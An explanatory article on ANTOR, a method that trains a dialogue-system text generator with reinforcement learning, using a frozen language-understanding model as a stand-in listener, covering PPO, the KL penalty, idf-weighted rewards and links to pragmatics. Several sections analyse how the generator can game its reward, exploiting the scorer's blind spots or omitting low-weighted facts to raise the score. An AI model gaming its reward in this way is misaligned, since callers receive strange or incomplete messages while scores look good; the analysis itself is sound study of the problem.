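# Using a language understanding model as a stand-in for the user when training a text generator

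## Why let a model judge whether a sentence will be understood?

One way to train a text generator is to use a second model in place of the user. The generator receives a meaning to convey and writes an utterance. The second model, the comprehension model, infers a meaning from the utterance, and the generator receives a reward when that meaning matches the original. Researchers have used this form of reinforcement learning for dialogue systems, image captions, written explanations, and games in which one player describes an object and another picks it out. The clearest case is ANTOR, a method for the part of a dialogue system that puts its messages into words, which Ohashi and Higashinaka (2022) built in *Adaptive Natural Language Generation for Task-oriented Dialogue via Reinforcement Learning*.

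In one of their examples, a caller asks a booking system for a restaurant in the centre of town, and the database holds 21 that fit. The system could reply, "There are 21 restaurants in the centre of town", which works well enough in a quiet room. But on a bad line the caller may mishear the number, and a child or a beginner in English may need plainer words.

### From the caller's words to the system's

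A task-oriented dialogue system helps someone do something through conversation, such as book a table or a train. The traditional design is a pipeline of four modules, which Zhang (2025) describes in *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality*, using restaurant examples similar to those here. When a caller asks for a restaurant in the centre, the natural language understanding (NLU) module extracts the intent, which is to specify an area, and the detail, which is the centre. Dialogue state tracking adds this to anything the caller has already specified, such as a price range, and the system searches its database for restaurants that meet all the requirements. The policy module chooses the next action based on the state of the conversation and the search results. If there is one match, it might recommend that restaurant; if there are 21,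 it makes more sense to report the number. Natural language generation then turns the chosen action into a sentence. A spoken system also needs speech recognition at the start and speech synthesis at the end, as the survey *Dialogue Systems Engineering* (2025) describes. *Spec-TOD* (2025) lists the passing of errors from early modules to later ones among the weaknesses of this design. A badly chosen sentence from the generation module can also mislead the caller, whose next reply will then be based on that misunderstanding.

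What passes from the policy module to the generator is a dialogue act, the meaning that the system wants to convey. Ohashi and Higashinaka write it as a set of triples of intent, slot and value. The restaurant message needs two:

- (Restaurant-Inform, Choice, 21)
- (Restaurant-Inform, Area, centre of town)

The intent gives the domain and the purpose (informing, as opposed to requesting), the slot gives the category of information, and the value fills it in. The triples don't fix the wording, so "You have 21 places to choose from, all central" would convey much the same act. Because an NLU module turns sentences back into triples, a program can check whether a sentence still conveys the intended act. The NLU module in the pipeline interprets what callers say, whereas ANTOR uses one trained on the system's own utterances to stand in for the caller.

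Many newer systems have dropped the separate modules. *DuIVRS-2* (2026), a paper on an automatic voice system for collecting facts about places, describes a general move towards one large language model that handles the conversation end to end. Some new systems keep the older division, though. *clem:todd* (Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2025) tests a design with a single language model alongside designs in which language models fill separate roles for detecting intent, extracting slots, managing the dialogue and writing the response. The choice matters because a comprehension reward needs an explicit meaning to compare against, and a model that goes straight from conversation to reply has none written down unless its designers make it produce one.

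### What imitation leaves out

The usual way to build the generator is to have it imitate people. Developers collect dialogue acts together with the sentences that humans used to express them, and they adjust the model's parameters θ so that each word of the human sentence becomes as probable as possible given the act and the words before it. In symbols, training maximises

Σ log ρ_θ(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

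summed over the whole collection, where the x's are the pieces of the dialogue act followed by those of the sentence. Ohashi and Higashinaka had 56,750 such pairs from MultiWOZ, a set of written conversations between tourists and the clerk of an information centre. A generator with this training and no more is the reference generator.

A generator trained to imitate human-written sentences learns their typical wording. If the clerks mostly wrote "There are 21 restaurants in the centre of town", so will the model, because nothing in its training objective depends on a listener. This matters because sentences with the same meaning can differ in how easy they are to understand. *Human Speech Perception in Noise* (Chingacham, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about growing up in a generation that "did need all those things". Two paraphrases of it differ only in their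 last words, "a child" in one and "young" in the other, and a writer would have no reason to prefer either. When listeners heard the sentences over a babble of voices louder than the speech, they made fewer errors on the version with "a child" than on the original, and far more on the version with "young".

An alternative is to ask a language model directly for wording that stays intelligible in noise. Chingacham and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5, and the results became odder the more they told it about the noise. In one case, it added an opening phrase about loud chatter to a sentence about a part-time job at a law firm. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so this mistake is weak evidence about current models, but the result with human listeners does not depend on it.

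The other way to improve a generator that learns by imitation is to give it better data, with examples of people speaking successfully to the kind of listener it will have, in the same kind of environment. Ohashi and Higashinaka consider it impractical to create training data for every environment and every user. Janarthanam and Lemon (2014), in *Adaptive Generation in Dialogue Systems Using Dynamic User Modeling*, describe the same problem in technical support, where a system would need many annotated conversations in which an expert adapts to laypeople of all types. They also question whether such conversations would be good models. Experts tend to misjudge what non-experts know, which psychologists call the curse of expertise, and a generator that imitated experts would copy their misjudgements.

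### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning trains a system with a score instead of an example to copy. Dethlefs and Cuayáhuitl, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Situated Natural Language Generation*, say the designer tells the system "what to achieve, but not how to achieve it". The learner follows a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation (unrelated to the policy module above). For a text generator, the policy is the generator itself, which gives a probability to every possible next word and therefore to every possible sentence. Training repeats four steps: take a dialogue act, sample an utterance from the generator, obtain a reward for it, and shift the probabilities so that utterances with high rewards become more likely. Because the sampling is random, the generator sometimes produces a phrasing that the clerks rarely used, and the reward shows whether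 it was good.

There is a technical obstacle. Ordinary neural network training follows the slope of a score with respect to the parameters, but a choice among discrete words stands between the parameters and the reward, and a count of matching triples has no slope. Policy-gradient methods get round this with an identity:

∇ E[R(U)] = E[ R(U) · ∇ log π(U | A) ]

A is the dialogue act, U the sampled utterance, π the generator's probability for it and R the reward. The right-hand side uses only the reward's value, so the scorer can be anything that returns a number. In practice, the algorithm first subtracts the expected reward. If utterances for the restaurant act score 0.7 on average, an utterance that scores 1 becomes more probable and one that scores 0.5 becomes less probable, even though both rewards are positive.

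Such updates are noisy, and one large step can ruin a working generator. ANTOR uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. PPO makes several small passes over each batch of scored samples and computes the ratio of each choice's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Once that ratio has moved past a set margin, commonly 20 per cent, in the direction indicated by the score, moving it further brings no more gain.

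PPO limits how much the generator can change in each round of updates, but many small changes can still add up to a large one. Training therefore also uses a KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the generator's word choices move away from the reference generator's. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. A phrasing that the reference generator would almost never have produced must improve comprehension a lot to outweigh the penalty. The aim is to keep the habits of human phrasing that the generator learned by imitation and change only those that make it harder for the listener to understand.

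### Why the scorer is a model

Callers are the natural judges of whether they understand a sentence, but training requires too many judgements to collect easily from people. ANTOR's training ran for 60 rounds of 1,024 utterances, or just over 61,000. At ten seconds per utterance, a human listener would need about 170 hours to judge one run, and the experimenters would need another run for each kind of noise or user. Reusing old judgements would not help much, because the generator keeps producing new sentences as it changes.

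Longer texts take people longer to judge. In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people each read six summaries of medical research and answered questions about them, which took 88 minutes on average, or more than 70 hours in total for 300 readings. Evaluation needs far fewer judgements than training. Even so, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports that many researchers have turned to automatic measures for it because human judges are expensive and slow, although human evaluation remains the standard.

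A comprehension model can judge a sentence in a fraction of a second, as often as training requires. The experimenter can also deliberately weaken its comprehension by corrupting its input or restricting its vocabulary, which is hard to do with volunteers. But people may not understand the same sentences the model does, and a generator trained to score well may come to produce sentences that suit the model but are harder for people to understand.

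### Signals, maxims and simulated users

The idea that a message succeeds when its receiver recovers what the sender meant is much older than the method. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis described signalling games, in which a sender sees which of several situations holds and chooses a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action, and both gain if the action suits the situation. One lantern can mean that the enemy is coming by land and two by sea, but swapping the meanings would work just as well if sender and receiver both followed the arrangement. A reference game is a version suited to experiments, in which a speaker describes a target object and a listener has to pick it out from several objects that both can see. ANTOR is close to a reference game with the dialogue act as the target and the NLU module as the listener. The difference is that Lewis's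 players can settle on any code, whereas a booking system has to use the English its callers already speak.

Paul Grice's "Logic and Conversation" (1975) lists what hearers expect of a cooperative speaker: to give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, to be truthful, to be relevant, and to be clear and brief. A comprehension reward covers only some of these expectations. If the comprehension model can extract the triples from a rambling sentence as easily as from a short one, both sentences get the same reward.

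Early work on using reinforcement learning to word a system's messages addressed Grice's demand for the right amount of information. In *Natural Language Generation as Planning Under Uncertainty for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016, first published in 2009), Rieser and Lemon let a system learn whether to summarise a set of restaurants, compare them, recommend one, or do several of these in turn. They used ratings from people who overheard such presentations to estimate that each extra attribute mentioned raised the score by 0.775 points and each extra sentence lowered it by 0.301. They then added a reward of 100 points if a simulated user went along with the system's goal, for instance by choosing a restaurant, and a penalty of 100 if the user quit. The simulated user was a small table of probabilities set by hand. It pursued the goal 60 per cent of the time after a medium-length presentation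 and quit 60 per cent of the time after a long one. The learned policy earned more reward than seven fixed strategies, but only in simulation, so the result shows that the learning worked but not whether diners would agree.

*Learning to Adapt to Unknown Users* (Janarthanam and Lemon, 2010) came closer to the question of whether a user will understand. Its system talked people through setting up a broadband connection and had to choose, for each of 13 objects, between jargon ("broadband filter") and a description ("small white box"). The simulated user, built from 17 recorded dialogues, was more likely to ask for clarification when it met a difficult term it did not know. A policy trained on this simulation chose the fitting expression 79.7 per cent of the time, against 69.7 per cent for a policy trained on a cruder, rule-based simulation. The first policy had an advantage, because the test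 users came from the simulation it was trained on. Still, the same system learned to choose differently when it was trained with a different simulated user.

In their 2014 study, real users completed the task in 99.47 per cent of cases with the learned policy and 84.7 per cent with a hand-coded one, and conversations with the learned policy were shorter. This is good evidence that training against an artificial user can carry over to people. The conditions were favourable, though, because human operators interpreted the users' speech and the policy could only choose between two ready-made kinds of expression, so it could not invent a bad one.

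Dethlefs and Cuayáhuitl used a task much like a reference game, in which a player moves through a virtual building and follows the system's instructions to press particular buttons among distractors. Since it was impractical to train with real players, they fitted classifiers to a corpus of human games to predict whether a player would do the right thing, do the wrong thing, wait or ask for help. The predictions were correct 78 per cent of the time for descriptions of buttons and 86 per cent for directions, whereas always guessing the most common reaction would have averaged 69 per cent. After about 150,000 training episodes, 19 people played 57 games with two learned versions of the system. They won 80 per cent of games with the better version and 61 per cent with the other, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of this size. A finer measure that included players' hesitations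 and requests for help clearly favoured the same version. The trial did not include an untrained or purely imitative system for comparison, so it gives little evidence of what the training itself added.

In the broadband and button studies, the simulated user responded to a description of the system's choice, such as "jargon, difficult object" or "colour mentioned, two distractors", rather than to a sentence. A comprehension model takes the words themselves as input, so the reward can depend on any detail of phrasing, including details that no designer thought to list as options.

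### Liked or understood

Much of this resembles how developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and PPO trains the text generator on those predictions, usually with a KL penalty. The reward model also stands in for people, partly because, as Zhang notes, enough good human feedback is expensive to obtain. But the raters judge which text they prefer, while a comprehension reward depends on whether the meaning came through. The right answer for comprehension is known beforehand, because it is the dialogue act that the generator was given.

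Callers may like a sentence that leaves out information and dislike one that includes all of it. "The centre is full of wonderful places to eat" may please a caller, but it omits the number of restaurants, which is 21. "Restaurants: 21. Area: centre of town" keeps all the information, but few callers would like it.

Real readers' ratings can also miss differences in how well a text is understood. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) took 50 abstracts of scientific papers, each with a plain-language summary written by a human, and had a language model write six more summaries of each under different instructions. The human and machine versions got about the same ratings from 150 crowd workers for simplicity, coherence, informativeness and faithfulness, so training on those ratings alone would have given the model almost nothing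 to correct. But people who had read the human versions did significantly better on multiple-choice questions about the content.

Ratings still carry some information about comprehension. In the same data, readers who rated a summary higher also tended to answer more questions correctly. The link was weak but held for every quality they rated. In the study by Chan and colleagues, summaries that a language model had tailored to each reader's questions beat expert-written ones on both comprehension and perceived quality. However, everyone read the expert versions first and discussed the research with a chatbot before reading a tailored summary, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from the conversation.

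That study measured comprehension with four questions per abstract, which medical annotators chose from ten drafted by GPT-4o. A dialogue system doesn't need such questions because the dialogue act already lists what the listener should understand.

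## How is understanding turned into a reward?

ANTOR turns that list into a score by comparing it with a second one, which the NLU module extracts from the generated sentence. The module receives the utterance U and predicts an act A′, and the reward grows with the overlap between A′ and the intended act A. Ohashi and Higashinaka arrange the training as a loop:

1. Pick a dialogue act A at random from the corpus.
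2. Sample an utterance U for it from the current generator.
3. Run the NLU module on U to get the predicted act A′.
4. Compare A′ with A and compute the comprehension reward r.
5. Subtract the KL penalty from r to get the final reward R.
6. After 1,024 utterances, adjust the generator by PPO and start again with the adjusted version.

The corpus supplies only the acts, and the sentences that the human clerks wrote play no direct part in the loop. The instructions for the public code from nu-dialogue show that the experimenter trains the NLU module beforehand and then leaves it fixed, so only the generator adapts. This rules out one easy way to succeed, in which the two modules develop a private code together, as the players in Lewis's signalling games may do.

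### The two comprehension models

Ohashi and Higashinaka ran the method separately with two NLU modules, one called MILU and one built on the language model BERT. *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog* (Liu, Takanobu and colleagues, 2020) had already compared the two on MultiWOZ. Both modules detect intents and tag slots. Intent detection labels the whole utterance, sometimes with several labels, since a clerk may report a number and ask a question in the same sentence. Slot tagging labels each word B if it begins a value, I if it continues one, and O if it lies outside any value. In "There are 21 restaurants in the centre of town", the tagger should label "21" as B for a Choice value, "centre" as B for an Area value, "of" and "town" as I for the same Area value, and the rest as O. A program then assembles the labels into triples.

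Some triples have no value that can be tagged in the sentence. For example, when the system asks where a caller wants to leave from, the slot is the departure point and the value is blank, so the module has to infer the triple from the whole utterance.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues introduced MILU in *ConvLab* (2019), a toolkit for building dialogue systems. MILU extends OneNet, an existing model that could handle values missing from its vocabulary but allowed only one intent per utterance, so that it allows several. Another of their existing models already handled several intents but could not detect new values. MILU is a recurrent network that processes the sentence in both directions, with attention layers that, according to *Show Us the Way* (2020), are used for the slot labels and the domain and intent labels.

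BERT had already learned a good deal about English from a large body of general text. *ConvLab-2* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2020) turned it into an NLU module by adding two small networks, one for intents and one for slots, and training the whole model on labelled dialogue. The difference between the modules is useful to the experiment because a gain that appeared with only one of them might come from a quirk of its architecture.

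### Counting triples

A predicted triple counts as correct only if its intent, slot and value all match an intended triple. Three counts follow:

- true positives (TP): triples in both A and A′
- false negatives (FN): triples in A that are missing from A′
- false positives (FP): triples in A′ that are not in A

The reward uses the F1 score, which combines the share of intended triples that the module recovered with the share of its predictions that were right:

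F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Ohashi and Higashinaka also report a stricter measure, though they do not train on it:

Accuracy = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

For a single utterance, accuracy equals F1 / (2 − F1), so the two measures always rank utterances in the same order. Suppose the system has to convey the restaurant act, which has two triples, for the number and the area. The last row of the table is for a different act, which has three triples.

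| What the module recovers | TP | FP | FN | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both triples | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both, plus one that nobody intended | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| The area, but no number | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| The area, and the number as 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Three facts, all with the wrong intent | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A misread number lowers the reward more than a missed one because it counts as two errors, one for the missing true value and one for the false value in its place. This suits a booking system, where a caller who mishears a number, unlike one who misses it, has no reason to ask again.

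The last row comes from a real case. The system had to recommend a restaurant called Charlie Chan and give its price range (cheap) and postcode. The reference generator wrote "charlie chan is a cheap restaurant and the postcode is cb21db". The BERT module found all three facts in the sentence but labelled them "inform" where the act had "recommend". The intent is part of every triple, so none of the three matched, and F1 was zero. In the version of these modules that Liu and colleagues describe, the network first predicts the domain and intent, then adds them to the front of the sentence before tagging the slots, so one wrong intent can lead to errors in everything else.

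This measure gives 0.5 to a sentence that the module interprets as giving the wrong number of restaurants, and zero to one that conveys the name, price and postcode correctly. Few callers would agree with that ranking. The strict rule has some justification, because a recommendation tells the caller that the system favours this restaurant over others, and the second sentence, a plain statement, leaves that out. But the count treats this one missing nuance as three complete failures. A score that gave partial credit for the right slot and value would put the second sentence much nearer the top.

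After training, the generator began its sentence for the same act with "I recommend charlie chan", and the module recovered all three triples. Ohashi and Higashinaka say that people would not have struggled with the original sentence as the module did, and they expect a generator trained with human listeners to adapt differently.

### Extra weight for rare messages

Step 1 of the loop draws acts from the corpus as they come, so the generator practises common messages far more often than rare ones. To compensate, the reward multiplies F1 by a weight:

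r(A, A′) = F1(A, A′) · (1/TP) · Σ idf(I, s)

The sum runs over the recovered triples, and I and s are the intent and slot of each. The abbreviation idf stands for inverse document frequency, a measure from text search. The University of Toronto's *11 Dialogue* (2020), a set of lecture slides, illustrates it with two words that occur about equally often in a collection of documents, "kernel" and "try". "Kernel" appears in fewer than half as many documents, so it is more specific and gets a higher weight. In ANTOR, pairs of intent and slot take the place of words. Ohashi and Higashinaka do not print the formula for the weight, but the usual one is

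idf(I, s) = log(N / n)

where N is the number of dialogue acts in the corpus and n is the number that contain the pair.

Their counts from the test data give a rough idea of the weights. Of 7,372 acts, 142 include a request for a taxi's departure point, which gives a weight of about 3.9 with natural logarithms. The price of a recommended restaurant occurs 49 times, for a weight of 5.0, and the number of people in an offer to book a train only 6 times, for a weight of 7.1. If the training data have similar proportions, the generator practises the taxi request about 1,200 times in a full run and the train offer about 50 times. The train offer is 24 times rarer but has less than twice the weight, so the correction is mild.

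The weight widens the gap in reward between success and failure on rare acts. A generator that conveys the train offer receives 7.1 more than one that fails, compared with 3.9 for the taxi request, so each rare example changes the generator more. A bonus given to every utterance, whether or not it succeeded, would not have this effect because PPO would cancel it out when subtracting the expected reward.

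When the module recovers nothing, as with the Charlie Chan sentence, the formula as printed is undefined because it divides by TP, which is zero. Presumably r is meant to be zero in this case, since F1 is zero and no recovered triple contributes any weight.

The same average can also reward the generator for omitting part of an act, which is a less obvious flaw. Suppose an act combines the rare train offer, with a weight of 7.1, and a courtesy that turns up in a fifth of all acts, with a weight of 1.6. If the module recovers both, F1 is 1 and the average weight is about 4.4, so r is 4.4. If the generator leaves the courtesy out, F1 falls to 0.67, but the average now covers only the rare triple, so r rises to 4.7. In an act with two triples, omitting the lower-weighted one raises r whenever the other weight is more than three times as large.

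Averaging over the intended triples instead of the recovered ones would fix both problems. The weight would then be the same for every utterance written for a given act, so leaving out a triple could never raise the reward, and the formula would never divide by zero. The flaw probably did little damage in practice. The test F1 scores that Ohashi and Higashinaka report do not use these weights, and with the BERT module they rose from 83.6 to 90.7 per cent, which would be hard to achieve if the generator were dropping many facts.

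### From reward to update

The final reward subtracts the KL penalty:

R(A, A′, U) = r(A, A′) − β · log( π(U | A) / ρ(U | A) )

Here π(U | A) is the probability the current generator gives to the utterance, ρ(U | A) is the probability the reference generator gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Ohashi and Higashinaka set β to 0.1.

If all three triples in the recommendation example have a weight of 5, a sentence that begins with "I recommend" and conveys all three has an r of 5. If the current generator is 1,000 times as likely to produce it as the reference generator was, the logarithm is 6.9 and the penalty is 0.69, which leaves an R of about 4.3. The old wording has an r of zero. If it is now 100 times less likely than under the reference generator, the logarithm is −4.6 and the penalty becomes a bonus of 0.46. Single utterances can gain from the term in this way, but the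 logarithm's average over everything the current generator produces is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two generators, which is never negative.

A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per word. Many slight shifts in wording can therefore add up to a large deduction from the reward. The method has changed little. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a software library that trains language models, describes the penalty as β times a sum over the pieces of the text.

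The comprehension score arrives only when the sentence is complete, so training needs a way to decide which words deserve the credit. ANTOR adds a layer to the generator that estimates, at each point in the sentence, the reward still to come. PPO trains this layer, called a value function, alongside the generator. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL* explains that estimates for each word make the training signal less noisy than the final reward alone. Suppose the generator is recommending a restaurant. Once it has written "I recommend", the understanding module will probably assign the right intent, so a well-trained value function raises its estimate at that point. The word "recommend" then gets most of the credit, and the restaurant's name, which would have appeared in any version, gets little. A setting called λ controls how much the calculation relies on the actual outcome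 instead of these estimates. At 1 it uses only the outcome, and ANTOR's 0.95 is close to that.

For the generator, Ohashi and Higashinaka used the 117-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which was small even in 2022. They trained it by imitation, with five passes over the MultiWOZ pairs. The model receives the dialogue act as ordinary text, with symbols separating the intent, slot and value. One marker shows where the act begins, and another shows where the sentence begins.

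Reinforcement learning sampled about 61,000 utterances, close to the number of pairs in the corpus, so each act came up about once on average. Each of the 60 rounds made four passes over its 1,024 utterances and adjusted the parameters after every utterance, for about 246,000 adjustments in all. The adjustments were small because the learning rate started at a tenth of the rate used for imitation and declined from there.

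For the final test, the generator wrote one sentence for each of the 7,372 acts in the test data, choosing the most probable word at every step instead of sampling. Ohashi and Higashinaka repeated the training with five random seeds and averaged the scores. To simulate other listeners, they garbled the sentence before it reached the module or trained the module on simpler language, and kept the rest of the loop the same. *Universal Post-Processing Networks for Joint Optimization of Modules in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2025) later went beyond a single module.

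### What the score leaves out

Tone and grammar affect r only where they change the module's labels. "21 restaurant, centre of town, you choose" gets the same reward as a well-formed sentence if the module extracts the number and the area from both. The KL penalty discourages bad grammar somewhat, because the reference generator would rarely produce the clipped version. But the penalty depends only on how improbable a sentence is, so a clear sentence that no clerk would have thought of gets the same penalty as an equally improbable broken one.

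Content outside the label set also doesn't affect the reward. If the generator adds that all 21 restaurants welcome dogs, and no label covers dogs, the module has no triple to predict, so the reward stays the same whether or not the claim is true. The false positives therefore catch only invented facts of the kinds that MultiWOZ labels, such as a wrong price or area. Repetition doesn't affect the reward either, since A′ is a set and can contain each triple only once.

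The score also doesn't depend on the conversation so far. In another of Ohashi and Higashinaka's examples, the system has to ask a caller when and where a taxi should pick them up. The reference generator wrote "What time would you like to leave and where are you departing from?", and the BERT module interpreted it as a question about a train. A caller who had just ordered a taxi would hardly make that mistake, but the module received only that one sentence. The trained generator instead wrote "Where would you like to be picked up and at what time?", which fits a taxi but not a train.

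Such modules often confuse domains. When Zhu and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated dialogues through a demonstration system, its BERT module misread 34 per cent of requests for a hotel's postcode as being about a hospital, and another 32 per cent as being about a tourist attraction. Context might have helped in the taxi example, and it is not hard to supply. Liu and colleagues gave their modules the preceding turns as well as the current one. Without context, the reward pushes the generator to make every sentence clear on its own. That may help a caller who has lost track of the conversation, but it can also make the generator repeat what other callers already know.

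### One corpus for both models

The generator and the NLU module learn from the same MultiWOZ pairs. A module trained without examples of the clerks' style might misinterpret nearly everything at first, and if every utterance scores zero, the generator has nothing to learn from. With the shared training data, most of the reference generator's sentences receive some reward from the start, and the differences in reward give the generator useful information.

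But the module also learns the habits of whoever labelled the corpus. Whether "charlie chan is a cheap restaurant" informs or recommends is partly a matter of convention, and the module learns whichever words happened to go with each label. When the generator learns to write "recommend", it gets the same reward whether the word makes the sentence's purpose clearer to callers or only supplies a cue that the module learned from the labels.

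Labels can greatly affect how well a module seems to understand. *Show Us the Way* reports an F1 of 78.65 per cent for the original MILU on what customers wrote in MultiWOZ, whereas Liu and colleagues measured 91.33 per cent on a later version of the corpus with cleaned-up labels. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

A module trained on one corpus is also less reliable on language from outside it. Liu and colleagues took 120 combinations of dialogue acts from the test data, asked people to express each aloud in two different ways, and ran the recordings through a speech recogniser. MILU's F1 fell from 91.33 to 63.55 per cent and BERT's from 93.40 to 65.22. Recognition errors explain part of the drop, but when the researchers examined BERT's mistakes by hand, the largest group, 44 per cent, involved the variety of people's wording.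 Features of spoken language were involved in 29 per cent and noise in 25 per cent, and some mistakes belonged to more than one group.

These were customers' utterances, whereas ANTOR's modules interpret the system's, which are probably more uniform. The figures therefore don't measure how often ANTOR's reward was wrong, but they suggest that errors are most likely on phrasings unlike those in the corpus. Reinforcement learning produces more of these phrasings as the generator moves away from the clerks' habits. The test scores would not reveal such errors, because Ohashi and Higashinaka scored each trained generator with the same kind of module that had supplied its reward, and it would wrongly accept the same phrasings again.

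## What does this training optimise, and why not just pick the best candidate?

How far the generator moves towards phrasings that only its module accepts depends on the balance between the comprehension reward and the KL penalty. That balance has an exact solution. For a single dialogue act, let ρ(u) be the probability that the reference generator gives to an utterance u, π(u) the probability under the generator in training, and r(u) the comprehension reward. Training tries to maximise the average reward minus the average penalty:

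J(π) = E[ r(u) ] − β · E[ log( π(u) / ρ(u) ) ]

Both averages run over the utterances that the generator in training produces. The best possible generator is

π*(u) = ρ(u) · exp( r(u) / β ) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives r(u) = β log( π*(u) / ρ(u) ) + β log Z, and put the result into J. The terms with ρ cancel and leave

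J(π) = β log Z − β · E[ log( π(u) / π*(u) ) ]

The first term is the same for every generator. The expectation in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and π*, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so J is highest when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a recent version of this proof. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the result as a Bayesian update, with the reference generator as the prior, the reward supplying the evidence, and the tuned generator as the posterior.

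Training should therefore preserve the relative probabilities of sentences that earn the same reward. Suppose the module interprets "There are 21 restaurants in the centre of town" and "You have 21 places to choose from, all central" equally well. If the reference generator is 50 times as likely to produce the first as the second, the ideal tuned generator is too. Without the penalty, the optimal generator would put all its probability on whatever scores highest. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They acknowledge that in some tasks, such as translation, only the single best output may matter. A booking system is similar because each caller hears one sentence, so the penalty is useful here more for keeping the wording human than for keeping it varied.

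### One odd wording

Suppose the module misreads all the ordinary wordings of some act. Together they have a probability of 0.9999 under the reference generator, and each gets a reward of 0. One odd wording has a probability of 0.0001 and a reward of 1. With β at 0.1, the exponential multiplies the odd wording's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, raising it from 0.0001 to about 2.2. The ordinary wordings keep their combined weight of 0.9999, so the odd one ends up with 2.2 / 3.2, or about 69 per cent of the probability.

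| β | Factor exp(1/β) | Odd wording's share at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 69% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.998% |

The result is very sensitive to β. Lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the share of replies with the odd wording from about one in 70 to more than two in three. Korbak and colleagues concede that their theory offers little guidance on settings like this.

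For a given reward, the formula boosts an odd wording by the same factor, whatever the reason it scored well. The wording may be a clear phrase that the clerks never used, in which case callers benefit. Or it may exploit a blind spot, a kind of utterance on which the module's assessment differs from a person's, in which case callers hear something strange.

Ohashi and Higashinaka also set β to 0.1, but ANTOR's weights for rare messages make its rewards larger than 1. If the reward for a correct reading is 5, the factor is e⁵⁰, about 5 followed by 21 zeros. Even raising F1 from 0.8 to 1 on an act with that weight adds a full point of reward, which gives the factor of 22,000 in the table. At the true optimum, the penalty would barely restrain the generator whenever an odd wording scored better than the ordinary ones. The trained generator's published examples are still plain English, probably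 in part because training stopped well short of the optimum.

Training would fall short of the ideal distribution for several reasons. The generator learns only from sentences that it samples, and a full run draws about 61,000 of them, roughly one per act. A wording with a probability of 0.0001 would turn up about six times in the run if it suited every act, and almost certainly never if it suited only one. PPO also slows changes in probability. If the wording depends on a single unusual word, and each round raises that word's probability by about 20 per cent, going from 0.0001 to 0.69 takes 49 of the 60 rounds. Finally, one set of parameters has to serve every act and may be unable to represent the ideal distribution for each.

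Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target and failing to reach it. When the comprehension model is faulty, failing to reach the target can partly offset having chosen the wrong one, because a generator whose training stops early has had less time to find the faults. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often changes little in practice compared with stopping once the generator has moved a set distance from its starting point. It also cites a finding that, at a given distance, the penalty produces a higher score on the trained reward but no improvement in what the reward is supposed to measure. The number of training rounds may therefore matter as much as β.

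### The pragmatic speaker

The same optimum appears in a theory of how people talk. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, describe the Rational Speech Act model, in which speakers and listeners choose and interpret words by reasoning about each other. It starts from a literal listener, who knows what the words mean but does not think about why the speaker chose them. Let L(w | u) be the probability that this listener gives to the meaning w after hearing u. A speaker who wants to convey w then chooses u with a probability proportional to

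exp( α · log L(w | u) ) = L(w | u)^α

The number α measures how strongly the speaker favours informative utterances. Now let a generator's reward be the log probability that the comprehension model gives to the intended act A. The optimum becomes

π*(u) ∝ ρ(u) · L(A | u)^(1/β)

This is the Rational Speech Act speaker with α equal to 1/β, apart from the factor ρ(u), which favours the usual wordings. Goodman and Frank describe a version in which utterances have a cost. Setting that cost to −β log ρ(u), which is higher for unusual sentences, reproduces the factor exactly.

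One of their examples has three faces, one with a hat and glasses, one with only glasses and one with neither. The speaker can say "my friend has a hat" or "my friend has glasses". If the friend has both, "hat" identifies the face with certainty, while "glasses" leaves the literal listener with two equally likely faces. With α at 1, the speaker chooses "hat" two times in three. Suppose we add a reference generator that produces "glasses" nine times out of ten. At a β of 1, the tuned speaker chooses "hat" 18 per cent of the time, because the reference generator's preference for "glasses" outweighs the listener's greater certainty with "hat". At a β of 0.1, it chooses "hat" 99 per cent of the time.

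At a β of 1, the optimum is what we would get by sampling sentences from the reference generator and keeping each one with the probability that the listener understands it. At a β of 0.1, we would keep a sentence only if it passed that random check ten times in a row.

ANTOR's reward counts the triples in the module's single best guess, rather than using a log probability. A sentence that the module interprets correctly with 51 per cent confidence gets the same reward as one it interprets correctly with 99 per cent. Under the log-probability reward, with β at 0.1, this difference would multiply the probability of the second sentence relative to the first by about 760.

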